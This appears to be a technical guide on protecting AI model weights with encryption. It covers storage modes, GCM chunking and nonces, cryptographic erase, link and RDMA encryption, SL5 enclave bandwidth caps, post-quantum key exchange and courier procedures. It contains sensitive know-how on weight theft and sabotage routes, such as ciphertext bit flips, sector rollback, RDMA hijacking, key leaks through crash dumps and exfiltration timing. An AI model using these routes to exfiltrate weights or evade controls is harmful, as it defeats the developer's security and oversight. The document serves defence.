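*P* is the plaintext block and *C* is the ciphertext. The value *T*, called the tweak, depends on the block's position, so identical weights in two places produce different ciphertext. Multiplying by the constant *α* is a quick bit shift with an occasional correction. XTS uses two separate AES keys, *K₁* and *K₂*, so a "512-bit" key option on a configuration screen normally means XTS with two 256-bit keys.

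A full sector has no room for an authentication tag. NIST approves XTS for this case, where expanding the data to hold tags isn't feasible. Without a tag, every possible ciphertext decrypts to something, and the drive can't check whether the result is correct. Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, the NIST document that approves XTS, states that the mode does not authenticate the data or its source.

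For weights, this makes precise changes hard but still allows crude sabotage. If an attacker flips one bit of the ciphertext, the whole 16-byte block decrypts to random bits, which replaces eight bfloat16 weights with random values. About a quarter of random bfloat16 values are 2⁶⁴ or larger in magnitude, or aren't valid numbers. The block has about a 90 percent chance of containing at least one such weight, and one is usually enough to wreck the model's output so badly that somebody would notice.

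In a subtler attack, someone who kept a copy of some old sectors restores them after the developer has overwritten that checkpoint with the next one in the same place. The old sectors decrypt correctly, so the model ends up with a mixture of old and new weights. The attacker can also compare two snapshots to see which blocks changed, because XTS encrypts the same data at the same position to the same ciphertext.

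### The limits on XTS

NIST's current rules for XTS, published in 2010 as SP 800-38E, limit one data unit, which on a disk is one sector, to 2²⁰ blocks, or 16 MiB. Brož and Sedláček point out that nobody has explained the reason for this limit and that ordinary sectors are far below it. But a developer who used XTS to encrypt a file in 64 MiB data units would exceed it. According to NIST, XTS also wasn't designed for data in transit, so it is a poor choice for a file that will be sent to the second site.

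A newer limit applies to the key scope, which is the amount of data encrypted under one pair of keys. IEEE's 2025 version of the XTS standard sets a recommended maximum of 1 TiB and a compulsory maximum of 256 TiB, according to SNIA's *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (2026), a presentation from the storage industry's trade association. The example checkpoint is 1.8 TiB, so it alone exceeds the recommended maximum. The compulsory maximum would allow about 140 such checkpoints. It could affect a large storage array that uses one key pair for everything, and SNIA expects that most self-encrypting drives may need changes.

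The sources give different reasons for the limit, and Brož and Sedláček's is better. If two blocks happen to produce the same value of *P* ⊕ *T*, an attacker who can write data at one position could create ciphertext that decrypts to chosen data at the other. They estimate the chance of a match as the number of blocks squared, divided by 2¹²⁸. That is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, at 256 TiB and 2⁻⁵⁶ at 1 TiB (they print 2⁻⁵³, apparently a slip). They also note that smaller key scopes don't protect against someone who has only stolen the drive. SNIA's slides instead describe a growing risk that somebody finds the key by brute force, which can't be right for a 256-bit key, since encrypting more data doesn't make 10⁷⁷ keys easier to try.

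For a developer mainly worried about theft, the new limit is therefore largely a compliance matter, but NIST is adopting it. NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026) announced a draft revision of SP 800-38E that refers to the 2025 standard and includes limits on key scope, with comments due by 16 October 2026. A developer buying drives now should ask the vendor whether the firmware can divide the drive among several key pairs and whether that firmware will have a certificate.

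### AES-GCM and splitting the file

Files can grow by a few bytes, so file encryption can use GCM and store its tags. One GCM call can't cover the whole checkpoint, however. With the usual 96-bit nonce, GCM has 32 bits left in each 128-bit block for its counter. It reserves one counter value for the tag and never uses zero, which leaves

$$(2^{32} - 2) \times 16 \text{ bytes} = 2^{36} - 32 \text{ bytes}$$

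or just under 64 GiB. Beyond that the counter would repeat, and so would the keystream that hides the weights. SP 800-38D, NIST's standard for GCM, therefore forbids longer messages.

The 2 TB checkpoint needs at least 30 calls, but much smaller pieces are better. A program should not use decrypted data until it has checked the tag, and it can't check the tag until it has processed the whole piece. With 64 GiB pieces, each worker would have to hold 64 GiB in memory before it could release the first weight. With 64 MiB pieces, it waits a few hundredths of a second, and one damaged piece costs only 64 MiB of re-reading. The arithmetic is

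$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}}{64 \times 2^{20}} \approx 29{,}803 \text{ calls}$$

Each piece carries a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag, so the encrypted file is about 0.8 MB larger than the original.

GCM tags should be the full 128 bits. According to Ericsson's *Comments on NIST SP 800-38D* (2025), the chance of forging a tag rises with message length and with earlier attempts. For a 64 MiB piece and a 128-bit tag, one attempt has at most about a 2⁻¹⁰⁶ chance of succeeding, which is negligible. Short tags leave much less margin, and NIST is going to remove those below 96 bits from the standard.

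That change is part of a revision of SP 800-38D that was still at an early stage in mid-2026. NIST issued its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) before there was any draft text. NIST also plans a variant called wGCM, which would use a version of AES with 256-bit blocks and allow up to 2⁶⁴ calls per key. The example checkpoint doesn't need this variant. A developer can design for the existing standard with full-length tags and expect little trouble from the revision.

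### Choosing nonces

No two pieces of the weights may be encrypted with the same data key and nonce. Günther (2026) states in *AEAD Limits* that a GCM key and nonce may be used together only once. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) warns that a repeat can expose the authentication subkey, a secret value used to compute the tags, and anyone who has it can forge tags for altered weights.

One of the two ways the module can generate nonces is to pick 96 random bits for each piece. NIST then allows up to 2³² calls per key. For the 29,803 pieces of one checkpoint, the chance that any nonce repeats is about 6 × 10⁻²¹. Smaller pieces reach the call limit sooner because they require more calls. A tool that encrypts in 4 KiB pieces makes 488 million calls per checkpoint and would reach the limit during the ninth checkpoint under the same key.

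Alternatively, the module can build each nonce from a fixed field, which identifies the device, and a counter. The nonce never repeats if the counter always moves forward, but the cryptographer Gueron warns that tracking counters is often burdensome or prone to error. For example, suppose a training job crashes halfway through saving a checkpoint, restarts from slightly earlier, and saves again with the same data key and a counter reset to zero. It has now encrypted different weights under the same nonces, and both versions may still be on the disk.

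The safest arrangement is to use a new data key for each save attempt, including retries, and have the module generate random nonces. Generating nonces in the module also complies with the OpenSSL provider's ban on importing them for encryption.

### Binding pieces to their order and version

Each piece's GCM tag should also cover the piece's place in the checkpoint. Otherwise, every tag can be valid even when the checkpoint as a whole is not. This information goes in the associated data, which GCM authenticates but does not encrypt. For each piece, the associated data should contain the model's name and version, a random identifier for the save, the piece's number and the total number of pieces.

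The loading program must work out these values itself. If it reads them from a header beside each piece, an attacker can move the header along with the piece, and the check will pass. For example, when the program loads piece 17 of 29,803 of a named version, it should check the tag against those values and reject the piece if the tag doesn't match.

| Tampering | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Two pieces swapped | The piece number |
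| The end of the file cut off | The total number of pieces |
| A piece from another checkpoint | The separate data key and the save identifier |
| A complete old checkpoint in place of the new one | A version that the loader gets from a trusted source |
| New weights encrypted by someone who has the data key | A digital signature |

The last two require protection beyond GCM. An old checkpoint stored with its own wrapped key is still valid, and an attacker might prefer it because it lacks a later safety fix. Because the same data key encrypts and decrypts, an intruder on one GPU server could also use it to create a modified checkpoint with correct tags. The developer should therefore sign a short manifest for each model release, listing the version, the save identifier and a hash of the encrypted file. The GPU servers need only the public key to check it. RAND's list of controls for model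 weights also includes verifying them with hashes, checksums and digital signatures.

### The cost in time

Encryption slows loading only if the processor can't keep up with the storage. Recent server processors have special instructions for AES, and 3 GB per second per core is a cautious assumption for AES-256-GCM. At that speed, one core would take about 11 minutes to decrypt the 2 TB. The pieces can be decrypted independently, so many cores can share the work.

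| Source of the checkpoint | Assumed speed | Time to read 2 TB | Cores needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fast solid-state drive | 7 GB/s | 4 min 46 s | 3 |
| Network link of 100 gigabits per second | 12.5 GB/s | 2 min 40 s | 5 |
| Network link of 400 gigabits per second | 50 GB/s | 40 s | 17 |

GPU servers often have a hundred or more processor cores that are mostly idle while a model loads, so the program can decrypt each piece while the next one arrives. Encryption then adds well under a second to the load time. Copying the whole file first and then decrypting it on one core makes the same load over the 100-gigabit link take nearly 14 minutes instead of under three. Complaints about slow encryption usually have a similar cause.

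The result is similar for saving checkpoints during training. A checkpoint for the example model might be 14 TB, for reasons explained below, which is 55 GB per server when spread over 256 servers. Eight cores on each server would encrypt 55 GB in a little over two seconds, while writing it at 5 GB per second takes 11 seconds.

These are estimates for typical hardware, so the developer should measure the speed on its own machines. OpenSSL's `speed` command takes a few seconds, but the test must use the validated provider, not the default one. The developer should also confirm that the processor's AES instructions are enabled, because encryption can be ten or more times slower without them.

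### Copies that get missed

So far there has been one checkpoint in one known place. In practice a model leaves copies in many formats, and a thief needs only the worst-protected one. RAND recommends a central inventory of production models and keeping weights on secure servers, not on local devices. The inventory should go beyond production models and include the following:

- **Training checkpoints.** Training programs save the optimizer state, the running averages they use to adjust each weight, and often a more precise copy of the weights. A common arrangement takes 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the working copy, 4 for the precise copy and 8 for two averages. For the example model that is 14 TB. A run may leave dozens of these behind, and a late one is nearly as valuable as the finished model.
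- **Quantized versions.** These store each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the example model shrinks to about 500 GB. Engineers tend to make such copies for experiments, on machines with looser rules than the main store.
- **Fine-tuned versions.** A fully fine-tuned model is another complete copy. Some methods produce only a small adapter file, which is of little use without the original model, but many tools then merge the two and write out a full set of weights.
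- **Caches on GPU servers.** Serving software often converts a checkpoint to a faster format and keeps the result on the local drive. The program writes this file after decryption, so the original's file encryption no longer applies.
- **Backups and snapshots.** A snapshot of a GPU server's disk includes the cache. Backup tapes can use authenticated encryption too, since IEEE (2018) has a standard for devices that can store the extra bytes, and GCM is one of its modes.
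- **Crash dumps and swap files.** When a program crashes, the operating system may write the program's memory to disk. During loading, that memory contains decrypted weights and possibly the data key.

Crash dumps are the easiest way for a data key to leak, because engineers send them to colleagues and software vendors to diagnose faults. Anyone who finds the 32-byte key in a dump could decrypt every encrypted copy of that checkpoint. The developer should turn off dumps for programs that handle keys, or write them to an encrypted volume that few people can access. It should also turn off swap on the machines that run these programs.

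An inventory will still miss some copies of the weights, so it helps to scan for them too. Several common checkpoint formats begin with a readable list of the model's layers. A nightly scan for large files that start this way will find unencrypted copies and skip properly encrypted ones. Drive encryption limits the damage from copies the scan misses, but only against someone who takes the drive.

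### Destroying weights by destroying keys

Overwriting every copy of a 2 TB file is slow, and on solid-state drives unreliable, because the drive may keep old data in areas that the server can't reach. Cryptographic erase avoids this by destroying the key and leaving the ciphertext. NIST's guidance on it is SP 800-88, whose second revision became final in September 2025. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the July draft of that revision, says cryptographic erase typically takes a fraction of a second. For cloud storage it may be the only option, since the customer has no physical access to the disks.

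The draft treats destroying a key as destroying the data only under certain conditions. The device must have encrypted all the data before storing it. The draft rules the method out if somebody turned on encryption after the weights were already on the drive, because unencrypted remnants may survive, or if nobody knows which happened first. The organisation must destroy every copy of the key, or the wrapping keys that protect those copies. Federal agencies must use validated modules, since weak encryption would leave the data recoverable without the key.

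NIST's 2025 announcement of the final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* refers to the zeroization rules in ISO/IEC 19790, the standard behind FIPS 140-3, as the way to erase the keys themselves. It also mentions new guidance on when externally managed keys may be acceptable. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, summarises the final text as requiring at least 128 bits of security strength and a detailed record of each erasure. AES-256 easily meets the strength requirement.

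The usual problem with cryptographic erase is that copies of the key survive. In the example, deleting the wrapped data key at the first site doesn't make the weights unrecoverable while the second site still has its own, and last month's backup probably contains both. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erase when keys have been backed up or escrowed, unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where it kept them.

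The need to destroy every copy of a key conflicts with the need to back keys up. One solution is to give each model its own wrapping key at each site. Wrapped data keys spread through ordinary backups and are hard to count, but the wrapping keys exist only in a few HSMs and in offline backups with named holders. Once the developer has destroyed every copy of a model's wrapping keys, any wrapped data key left on an old tape is useless. If several models shared a wrapping key, destroying it would make all of them unrecoverable, so to erase only one, the developer would have to track down the tapes instead.

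Drive encryption lets a developer erase a single machine. When a GPU server's drive goes back to its manufacturer, the developer can't destroy the checkpoint's data key, because other servers still need it, but can destroy the drive's own key. This makes everything on that drive unreadable, including caches and crash dumps that never had file encryption. Self-encrypting drives suit this well because their encryption is always on and the controller can access the key's storage location. Chandramouli and Hibbard are more cautious about software encryption, which often keeps keys in the file system. They recommend combining it with another erasure method unless the organisation is sure it has destroyed every copy of the key.

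Neither kind of erasure affects plaintext elsewhere. GPU servers still running the model have the weights in memory and can write them out again, so the developer has to shut those servers down before it records the model as destroyed.

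## Moving weights over networks and on removable media

The example checkpoint crosses three kinds of network link: from the first site to the second, from storage to the GPU servers, and among the GPU servers while they train or run the model. On the first two, the file can stay encrypted under its data key the whole way, so link encryption is a second layer. Among the GPU servers, link encryption is usually the only layer, because the GPUs exchange numbers they are about to compute with, and they exchange them faster than software can encrypt them.

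### Ways to encrypt a link

| Method | What it encrypts | Where the traffic is decrypted | What needs the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | One connection between two programs | In the receiving program, or at a gateway in front of it | The encryption library, such as the OpenSSL provider (certificate 4985) |
| IPsec | Internet packets between two machines or two sites | In the receiving server's operating system, or in a gateway at the edge of the site | The operating system's cryptographic code, such as Red Hat's kernel module (certificate 5445), or the gateway |
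| MACsec | Ethernet traffic on one cable | In the switch or server at the other end of that cable | The device at each end |
| Optical encryptor | Everything on a fibre channel | In the matching encryptor at the far end | The encryptor |
| Encryption in the network card | Packets, using IPsec, MACsec or a similar protocol | In the receiving card, before the data reaches the server's memory | The card |

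TLS exposes plaintext on the fewest machines. MACsec decrypts each packet at every switch it crosses, so an attacker who controls one of those switches can copy the plaintext. An optical encryptor also hides the addresses and volume of traffic, which suits a leased fibre, but the traffic is unencrypted on all equipment behind the encryptor at either site.

Some network cards can take over the encryption of a TLS connection to save processor time. OpenSSL still sets up the connection, but its certificate doesn't cover encryption done by the card. A developer that needs validated cryptography should turn this feature off unless the card has its own certificate.

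Most of these methods use AES-GCM and build each nonce from a packet counter. MACsec's original counter has 32 bits. A 400-gigabit link carrying 4,096-byte packets uses up all 4.3 billion values in about six minutes, after which the devices must change keys or risk repeating a nonce. Newer equipment avoids this with a 64-bit counter. TLS 1.3 separately limits each AES-GCM key to about 24 million full-sized records, or roughly 390 GB. A single connection must therefore change keys at least five times to carry the 2 TB checkpoint, and the developer should check that its transfer program does so.

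### Between the two sites

The sensible arrangement is to use TLS between the two transfer programs and add a second layer of encryption at the edge of each site. TLS protects file names, requests and wrapped keys as well as the checkpoint. On the web, TLS usually authenticates only the server, so the developer has to configure both programs to present certificates. The second layer covers traffic that someone forgot to encrypt, such as log files or backups.

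Dedicated encryptors cost more than IPsec gateways for that outer layer, but server administrators normally have no access to them and so can't switch them off. Many of these encryptors have Level 3 certificates issued under FIPS 140-2, so a buyer should check that the exact model and firmware also have a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

If the second site is in a cloud, the developer usually can't install its own encryptor there. The provider's IPsec gateway decrypts the outer layer, so only TLS and file encryption protect the weights from the provider as they cross its network. These two layers work only if the provider doesn't run the machines that decrypt them.

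### From storage to the GPU servers

If the developer has encrypted the file itself, someone who taps the network cable gets only ciphertext. With other kinds of storage encryption, the file usually leaves the storage system unencrypted, and many file-sharing protocols don't encrypt it by default. The link then needs TLS, IPsec or MACsec.

The request for the data key needs more care than the file transfer and should always go over TLS, even if the HSM also encrypts the key for the server's module.

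Some systems shorten loading by moving files from storage straight into GPU memory, bypassing the CPU that would have decrypted them. The developer then has to go back to loading through the CPU, decrypt on the GPU, or decrypt in storage and rely on the link's encryption.

### Among the GPU servers

In one common way of training large models, each server stores a slice of the weights and collects the other slices over the network as it needs them, so the whole model passes through every server's network cards at every training step. Someone tapping one server's network traffic could copy the weights in less than a minute if its cards are fast enough. When several servers instead share the work of answering users, they mainly exchange intermediate results, which can reveal users' data but do not contain the weights.

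The traffic normally uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another server's memory without involving that server's processor. According to *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026), RDMA transfers more than 100 gigabits per second with delays of microseconds, but has no built-in encryption. RDMA also bypasses the operating system. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) notes that TLS therefore cannot be added in the usual way, which can confine RDMA to traffic inside a cluster.

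RDMA checks each packet's sequence number and, if the packet reads or writes remote memory, a key that identifies the memory region. Without encryption, anyone who can see a packet can copy both. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), a paper on a programmable network card, cites earlier research in which attackers easily hijacked existing connections. An attacker could use a hijacked connection to overwrite weights, or to request them from a server without its processor detecting it. Link encryption with authentication would stop both attacks.

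How much of this traffic the developer can encrypt depends on the network.

**RDMA over Ethernet** travels in ordinary internet packets, so a suitable network card can encrypt it with IPsec, or with MACsec on each cable. Another option is PSP, a protocol from Google that some cards support. Its main advantage is that it scales well, because a receiving card can calculate each connection's key from a master key when a packet arrives instead of storing thousands of keys.

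**InfiniBand** is a separate network type built for RDMA. IPsec and PSP work on IP packets and MACsec works on Ethernet frames, so none of them can encrypt InfiniBand's native RDMA traffic. InfiniBand's own keys control access between groups of machines but don't encrypt the data. The remaining options are to encrypt the data before it reaches the network card or to guard the cables.

Encrypting on the CPU takes too many cores at these speeds. A GPU server with eight 400-gigabit network cards can send 400 GB per second. If each core encrypts 3 GB per second, the server would need 134 cores to encrypt what it sends and another 134 to decrypt what it receives, which is more than most servers have. Encrypting on the network card frees those cores and adds perhaps 25 to 40 bytes to each packet, about 1 percent of a 4,096-byte packet. The effect on delay varies, and training is sensitive to delay,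 so the developer should time a real training step with encryption on and off before committing to this approach.

*Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024) describes a proposed design called sRDMA, in which small processors on the network card encrypt each packet and add an authentication code. Another proposal is to run AES in a programmable switch, but this leaves the cable between the server and the switch unprotected. Neither design helps much with compliance until a product based on it has a certificate.

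For now, a developer with an Ethernet cluster can encrypt RDMA if it buys network cards that support it, but may not be able to count the encryption as validated. A developer with InfiniBand will probably have to rely on physical protection, with locked racks, cables that never leave the guarded room, and an inventory of every device on the network. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, recommends starting from the high baseline of SP 800-53 and documenting where the networks between accelerators need compensating controls. The exception in the developer's SC-13 entry is a good place to document this. Links inside a server, such as PCIe and NVLink, need separate treatment.

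### The SL5 Standard's rules

The SL5 draft divides a developer's systems into a main network, with no outside connections, and "Weight Enclaves", the isolated areas where machines have direct access to protected weights. Its rules for moving data between buildings are stricter than any baseline:

- Traffic between facilities must pass through at least two encryptors in series, made by different suppliers and validated to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3.
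- Each enclave must be in one facility, and no two enclaves may connect directly over a network.
- Hardware must cap the rate at which data can leave an enclave.
- Any transfer too large for that cap must go on encrypted physical media.

The two encryptors therefore protect the main network's traffic, such as code and research results, and are not meant for sending checkpoints. The encryptors could carry the 2 TB checkpoint securely, but it would go from one enclave to the other on a drive, because a link fast enough to send a checkpoint would also be fast enough for a thief to copy the weights out.

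The rule on suppliers guards against flaws in one company's firmware, hardware or key management. It follows the "Rule of Two" from a National Security Agency (NSA) programme that uses layers of commercial products to protect classified data. NSA's *Capability Packages* gives approved designs for particular uses, including mobile access and Wi-Fi. If the two encryptors use separate keys, an attacker who breaks the outer one finds only the inner one's ciphertext.

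Two encryptors from one supplier give less protection than two from different suppliers. Thales (2023) describes a design with two Thales encryptors at each site, which run in different modes and have independently implemented key management. That design would not satisfy the SL5 rule, and both devices could still share a hardware flaw. The draft counts any two manufacturers as different, even if both bought the same encryption library, so the developer should compare the two modules' security policies to check for shared components.

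Using two encryptors at each end also causes more outages. If each device works 99.9 percent of the time and failures are independent, a link with one encryptor at each end is down for about 17 hours a year, and a link with two at each end is down for about 35. An encryptor that fails should block traffic rather than pass it unencrypted, so the developer needs spares. The draft does not specify how to design this backup equipment.

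Thiergart and colleagues chose Level 3 to go beyond FedRAMP, which requires validation but does not specify a level. They note that government contractors can get encryptors with NSA's stricter Type 1 certification, and they leave open whether Level 3 is enough against their chosen attacker. They are also unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand a capable state. All enclave traffic that leaves the secure area also needs a protected distribution system, such as hardened conduit with alarms, even if it is encrypted. Such a system is practical between neighbouring buildings but hardly between cities.

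The bandwidth cap is the most distinctive rule. It limits theft even if every other defence has failed, since the time to copy a file of *S* bytes at *B* bits per second is at least

$$T = \frac{8S}{B}$$

At a cap of 1 megabit per second, the 2 TB checkpoint takes 185 days to transfer. A 4-bit copy of 500 GB takes 46 days, so the developer should calculate the cap from the smallest version that would still be worth stealing. If two enclaves hold the same model, a thief can take half of the 4-bit copy from each and finish in 23 days. The cap has to be in hardware because an intruder who controls the software could raise it.

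The cap works only if the model's legitimate output is much smaller than its weights. One megabit per second carries roughly 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of text per second, which could support a lot of internal research. The draft suggests keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave to save capacity. It doesn't give a figure for the cap.

These rules are for a developer that uses its most sensitive models internally. The model in the running example answers outside users, so it couldn't run on the isolated SL5 network. The rules would also make it hard to train one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange updates about as large as the model. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest carrying updates between sites on drives once a day. A developer that can't accept the whole design can still cap outbound traffic from the servers that hold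 weights, setting the cap above their normal traffic.

### Post-quantum key establishment

Every network method above needs a shared key, and most systems still use elliptic curves to agree on one, which a large quantum computer could break. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a machine exists. ML-KEM removes this risk, as far as anyone knows, because breaking it would require solving a large set of equations that contain small errors.

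The receiving site chooses a random matrix *A* and two secret lists of small numbers, *s* and *e*. It publishes *A* and

$$t = As + e \pmod{3329}$$

Without *e*, anyone could find *s* with ordinary algebra. The sending site picks a random 256-bit secret *m* and small random values *r*, *e₁* and *e₂*, then sends

$$u = A^{T}r + e_1, \qquad v = t^{T}r + e_2 + 1665\,m$$

The receiver subtracts *sᵀu* from *v*, and the large terms cancel:

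$$v - s^{T}u = 1665\,m + (e^{T}r + e_2 - s^{T}e_1)$$

The part in brackets is small, so each result is close to either 0 or 1665 (half of 3329, rounded up), and the receiver can read off the bits of *m*. Both sites derive their shared key from *m*. The full algorithm uses polynomials instead of single numbers and includes a check that detects altered messages.

NSA has put ML-KEM into its Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), the set of algorithms for US national security systems. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) specifies the largest version, ML-KEM-1024, together with AES-256. The main dates come from several bodies:

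| Date | Requirement | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must comply with CNSA 2.0, with some exceptions | National security systems |
| 1 January 2028 | Products entering evaluation must comply with CNSA 2.0 in every cryptographic function | Products that vendors submit for use in those systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Post-quantum key establishment | Civilian agencies' high-impact systems and most valuable assets |
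| 31 December 2030 | Owners must phase out equipment that can't support CNSA 2.0 | National security systems |
| 31 December 2031 | CNSA 2.0 becomes mandatory, with some exceptions | National security systems |
| 31 December 2031 | Post-quantum signatures | Civilian agencies' high-impact systems and most valuable assets |

The 2028 date is from atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, which covers a policy letter from the body that evaluates these products. The dates for civilian agencies come from the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. NIST's proposed date for disallowing public-key methods that quantum computers can break is later, 2035, according to Stern's (2026) slides on CNSA 2.0.

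None of these dates directly binds private developers, but the executive order may affect some developers through contracts. It calls for a proposed purchasing rule that would require covered contractors to comply with NIST's FIPS standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030.

Few validated modules include ML-KEM so far. Validation took an average of 579 days in early 2024, according to *The 2027 Procurement Gate*. At that pace, a module that starts validation in January 2027 would get its certificate in August 2028, well after CNSA 2.0 becomes compulsory for new product evaluations. The executive order directs NIST to speed up the validation programme, which could shorten the wait.

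For TLS, a developer can move to OpenSSL's newer validated provider, 3.5.9, which includes ML-KEM. Using ML-KEM with IPsec is harder because the first messages of IPsec's key exchange are unencrypted and can cause problems above a certain size. An ML-KEM-1024 public key is 1,568 bytes, more than fits in a typical internet packet. NSA therefore expects IPsec to start with a small conventional key exchange, then run ML-KEM inside the encrypted channel.

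This is a hybrid, so an attacker has to break both methods. Many people favour hybrids because ML-KEM is newer and could have an undiscovered weakness. atsec reports that Anthropic's Claude model helped weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme based on a different problem. That result doesn't count directly against ML-KEM, but it shows that new schemes can still lose strength. NSA replies that security products fail more often through faulty implementation than through broken algorithms, and that hybrids add complexity and a second migration later. A hybrid seems worth using for the extra safety if a developer's software already supports one in TLS, but it probably isn't worth building from scratch.

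### Recording now and decrypting later

Unlike most state secrets, weights may lose much of their value within a few years. A simple test is to add the years the weights will be worth stealing to the years the developer will take to adopt ML-KEM. If the total is longer than the time until a capable quantum computer exists, recordings of encrypted transfers are a real threat. For weights that stay valuable for three years and a migration that takes two, the computer would have to arrive within five years to pose that threat. NSA doesn't know when one will arrive, and says expert assessments disagree significantly.

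The risk looks modest on commercial value alone, but some models stay in service for a long time as the basis of later versions. Old weights can also contain memorised private data, and a model with dangerous abilities would still have them years later, without the safeguards its developer put around it. Recording the encrypted transfer takes an attacker few resources, since 2 TB fits on one drive. If the developer sends the whole checkpoint over one TLS connection, an attacker who breaks that connection's key exchange can decrypt all of it, because TLS 1.3 calculates its later keys from the earlier ones.

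The developer can avoid most of the problem without waiting for new products. An attacker who breaks a recorded TLS connection still needs the data key, because the file sent over it is itself encrypted with AES-256. The main danger is therefore that the attacker also records the data key being sent from one HSM to the other under RSA or elliptic-curve encryption. Staff can instead carry a shared AES wrapping key between the two HSMs once, in a backup HSM or as separate parts, and use it to wrap every data key that the sites exchange, so that the recordings contain nothing a quantum computer is known to help decrypt.

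NSA similarly recommends pre-shared symmetric keys over unvalidated post-quantum algorithms in the near term, but warns that the keys are complex to manage. Sharing one key between two HSMs is manageable, but maintaining a separate shared key for each of several hundred servers would be much harder. Replacing the digital signatures used in network connections is less urgent, because a future quantum computer can't impersonate a site in a connection that has already ended.

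### Network or courier

The table compares a courier with a slow and a fast network link. The courier column assumes a six-hour journey and ten 2 TB drives connected at a time, each running at 1 GB per second. Staff write each drive, read it back to check it, and read it again at the other end.

| Amount | 1 Gbit/s | 400 Gbit/s | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB (the example checkpoint) | 4.4 hours | 40 seconds | 7.7 hours |
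| 14 TB (one training checkpoint) | 31 hours | 4 min 40 s | 7.7 hours |
| 200 TB (a hundred checkpoints) | 18.5 days | 67 minutes | 23 hours |

A courier is slower than either link for one checkpoint but faster than the slower link for anything much larger. Cheap USB drives may run at a fifth of the assumed speed, and copying the example checkpoint would then take longer than the journey.

The two methods also carry different risks. A network link is always there, and an intruder anywhere may be able to misuse it unnoticed. A drive in transit is exposed only for hours and only to people who can get near it, and the developer will normally notice if it disappears. A developer with a well-protected fast link has little reason to use couriers for routine copies. Couriers make sense where the second site has no fast link, or where the developer has deliberately limited the link's bandwidth.

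### A procedure for transport drives

MP-5 and MP-7 require control of such drives but let the organisation choose most of the method. The SL5 draft specifies only encrypted media with "appropriate physical safeguards". A workable procedure for the example checkpoint has six steps.

1. **Choose the drive.** It should have an active FIPS 140-3 certificate, preferably at Level 3, that matches its model and firmware. "FIPS 197" on the packaging refers only to AES and says nothing about the module. Capacity matters too: keypad drives of 512 GB would mean at least four for the 2 TB, and perhaps five after formatting.
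2. **Encrypt the file as well.** The transfer station should receive the checkpoint already encrypted with AES-GCM, so that neither the station nor the drive ever handles plaintext weights. It also copies the signed manifest. A separate data key for each journey takes one more pass of encryption, but if the drive goes missing, the developer can destroy that key without affecting its other copies.
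3. **Send the keys by another route.** The data key goes from one HSM to the other over the network, and only after the second site confirms that the drive has arrived intact. A named recipient gets the drive's PIN by phone. The courier has neither.
4. **Record custody.** The record lists the drive's serial number, the number on its tamper-evident seal, the hash of the encrypted file, and the name and time at each handover. Two people should travel with the drive if the weights justify it. A gap in the record counts as a possible theft of the ciphertext, even if the drive turns up later.
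5. **Verify on arrival.** Staff compare the seal and serial number with the record before they connect the drive, since somebody may have swapped it for one that attacks computers through the USB port. They connect it to an isolated station, which checks the manifest's signature and the file's hash. This needs no data key. Once the key arrives, the loading program checks the tag on each of the 29,803 pieces.
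6. **Erase the drive.** After the second site has a working copy, staff destroy the drive's own key, confirm that the old contents no longer open, and close the custody record. If the drive is faulty and can't confirm the erasure, they destroy it physically.

Splitting the file across several drives that travel separately gives some extra protection. A thief who steals one of four drives gets only a quarter of the ciphertext. Splitting the file also makes a delay more likely, because the second site can't load the model until the last drive arrives.

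### The 2010 flaw in validated USB drives

A flaw that became widely known in January 2010 is the best argument for taking the second step even when the drive already encrypts everything. IEEE Spectrum reported that the German security company SySS had found it could read encrypted USB drives from SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston within seconds, whatever the owner's password. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure*, all the affected drives had FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificates.

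SySS unlocked the drives without breaking their encryption. A program on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the drive the data that unlocked it. This data was always the same, so an attacker who could send it needed no password. Bruneau (2010), in *Secure USB Flaw Exposed*, reports a colleague's more serious claim that the data was the drives' internal encryption key, identical in every device the manufacturers made.

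Kingston recalled its affected drives, while SanDisk and Verbatim issued software updates. Verbatim said that the problem was only in the program on the computer, not in the drive. That defence is weak because an attacker can keep using the old program. An update helps only if it also makes the drive reject the old unlocking data.

According to Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010), NIST's first analysis also blamed the software that authorised decryption, not the module NIST had certified. This may have been correct about the module's boundary, but it didn't help owners, who had bought a certified drive and reasonably expected the password to protect their data. Schneier (2010), in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, argued that buyers take "certified" to mean "secure" without knowing what the certificate covers.

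If the example checkpoint had travelled on one of these drives without file encryption, a thief could have obtained all the weights in the time it takes to copy them. With file encryption and the data key still in the first site's HSM, the thief would have found only 2 TB of AES-GCM ciphertext on the drive.

Given this case, buyers can also ask the vendor whether the module inside the drive checks the password or a program on the computer does. The drive's security policy should show where the PIN enters the module and how it unlocks the key. A keypad on the drive is a good sign, because the PIN never passes through the computer. The drive should also erase its key after a few wrong attempts, since an eight-digit PIN has only 100 million possible values.

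## Decrypting weights in GPU memory

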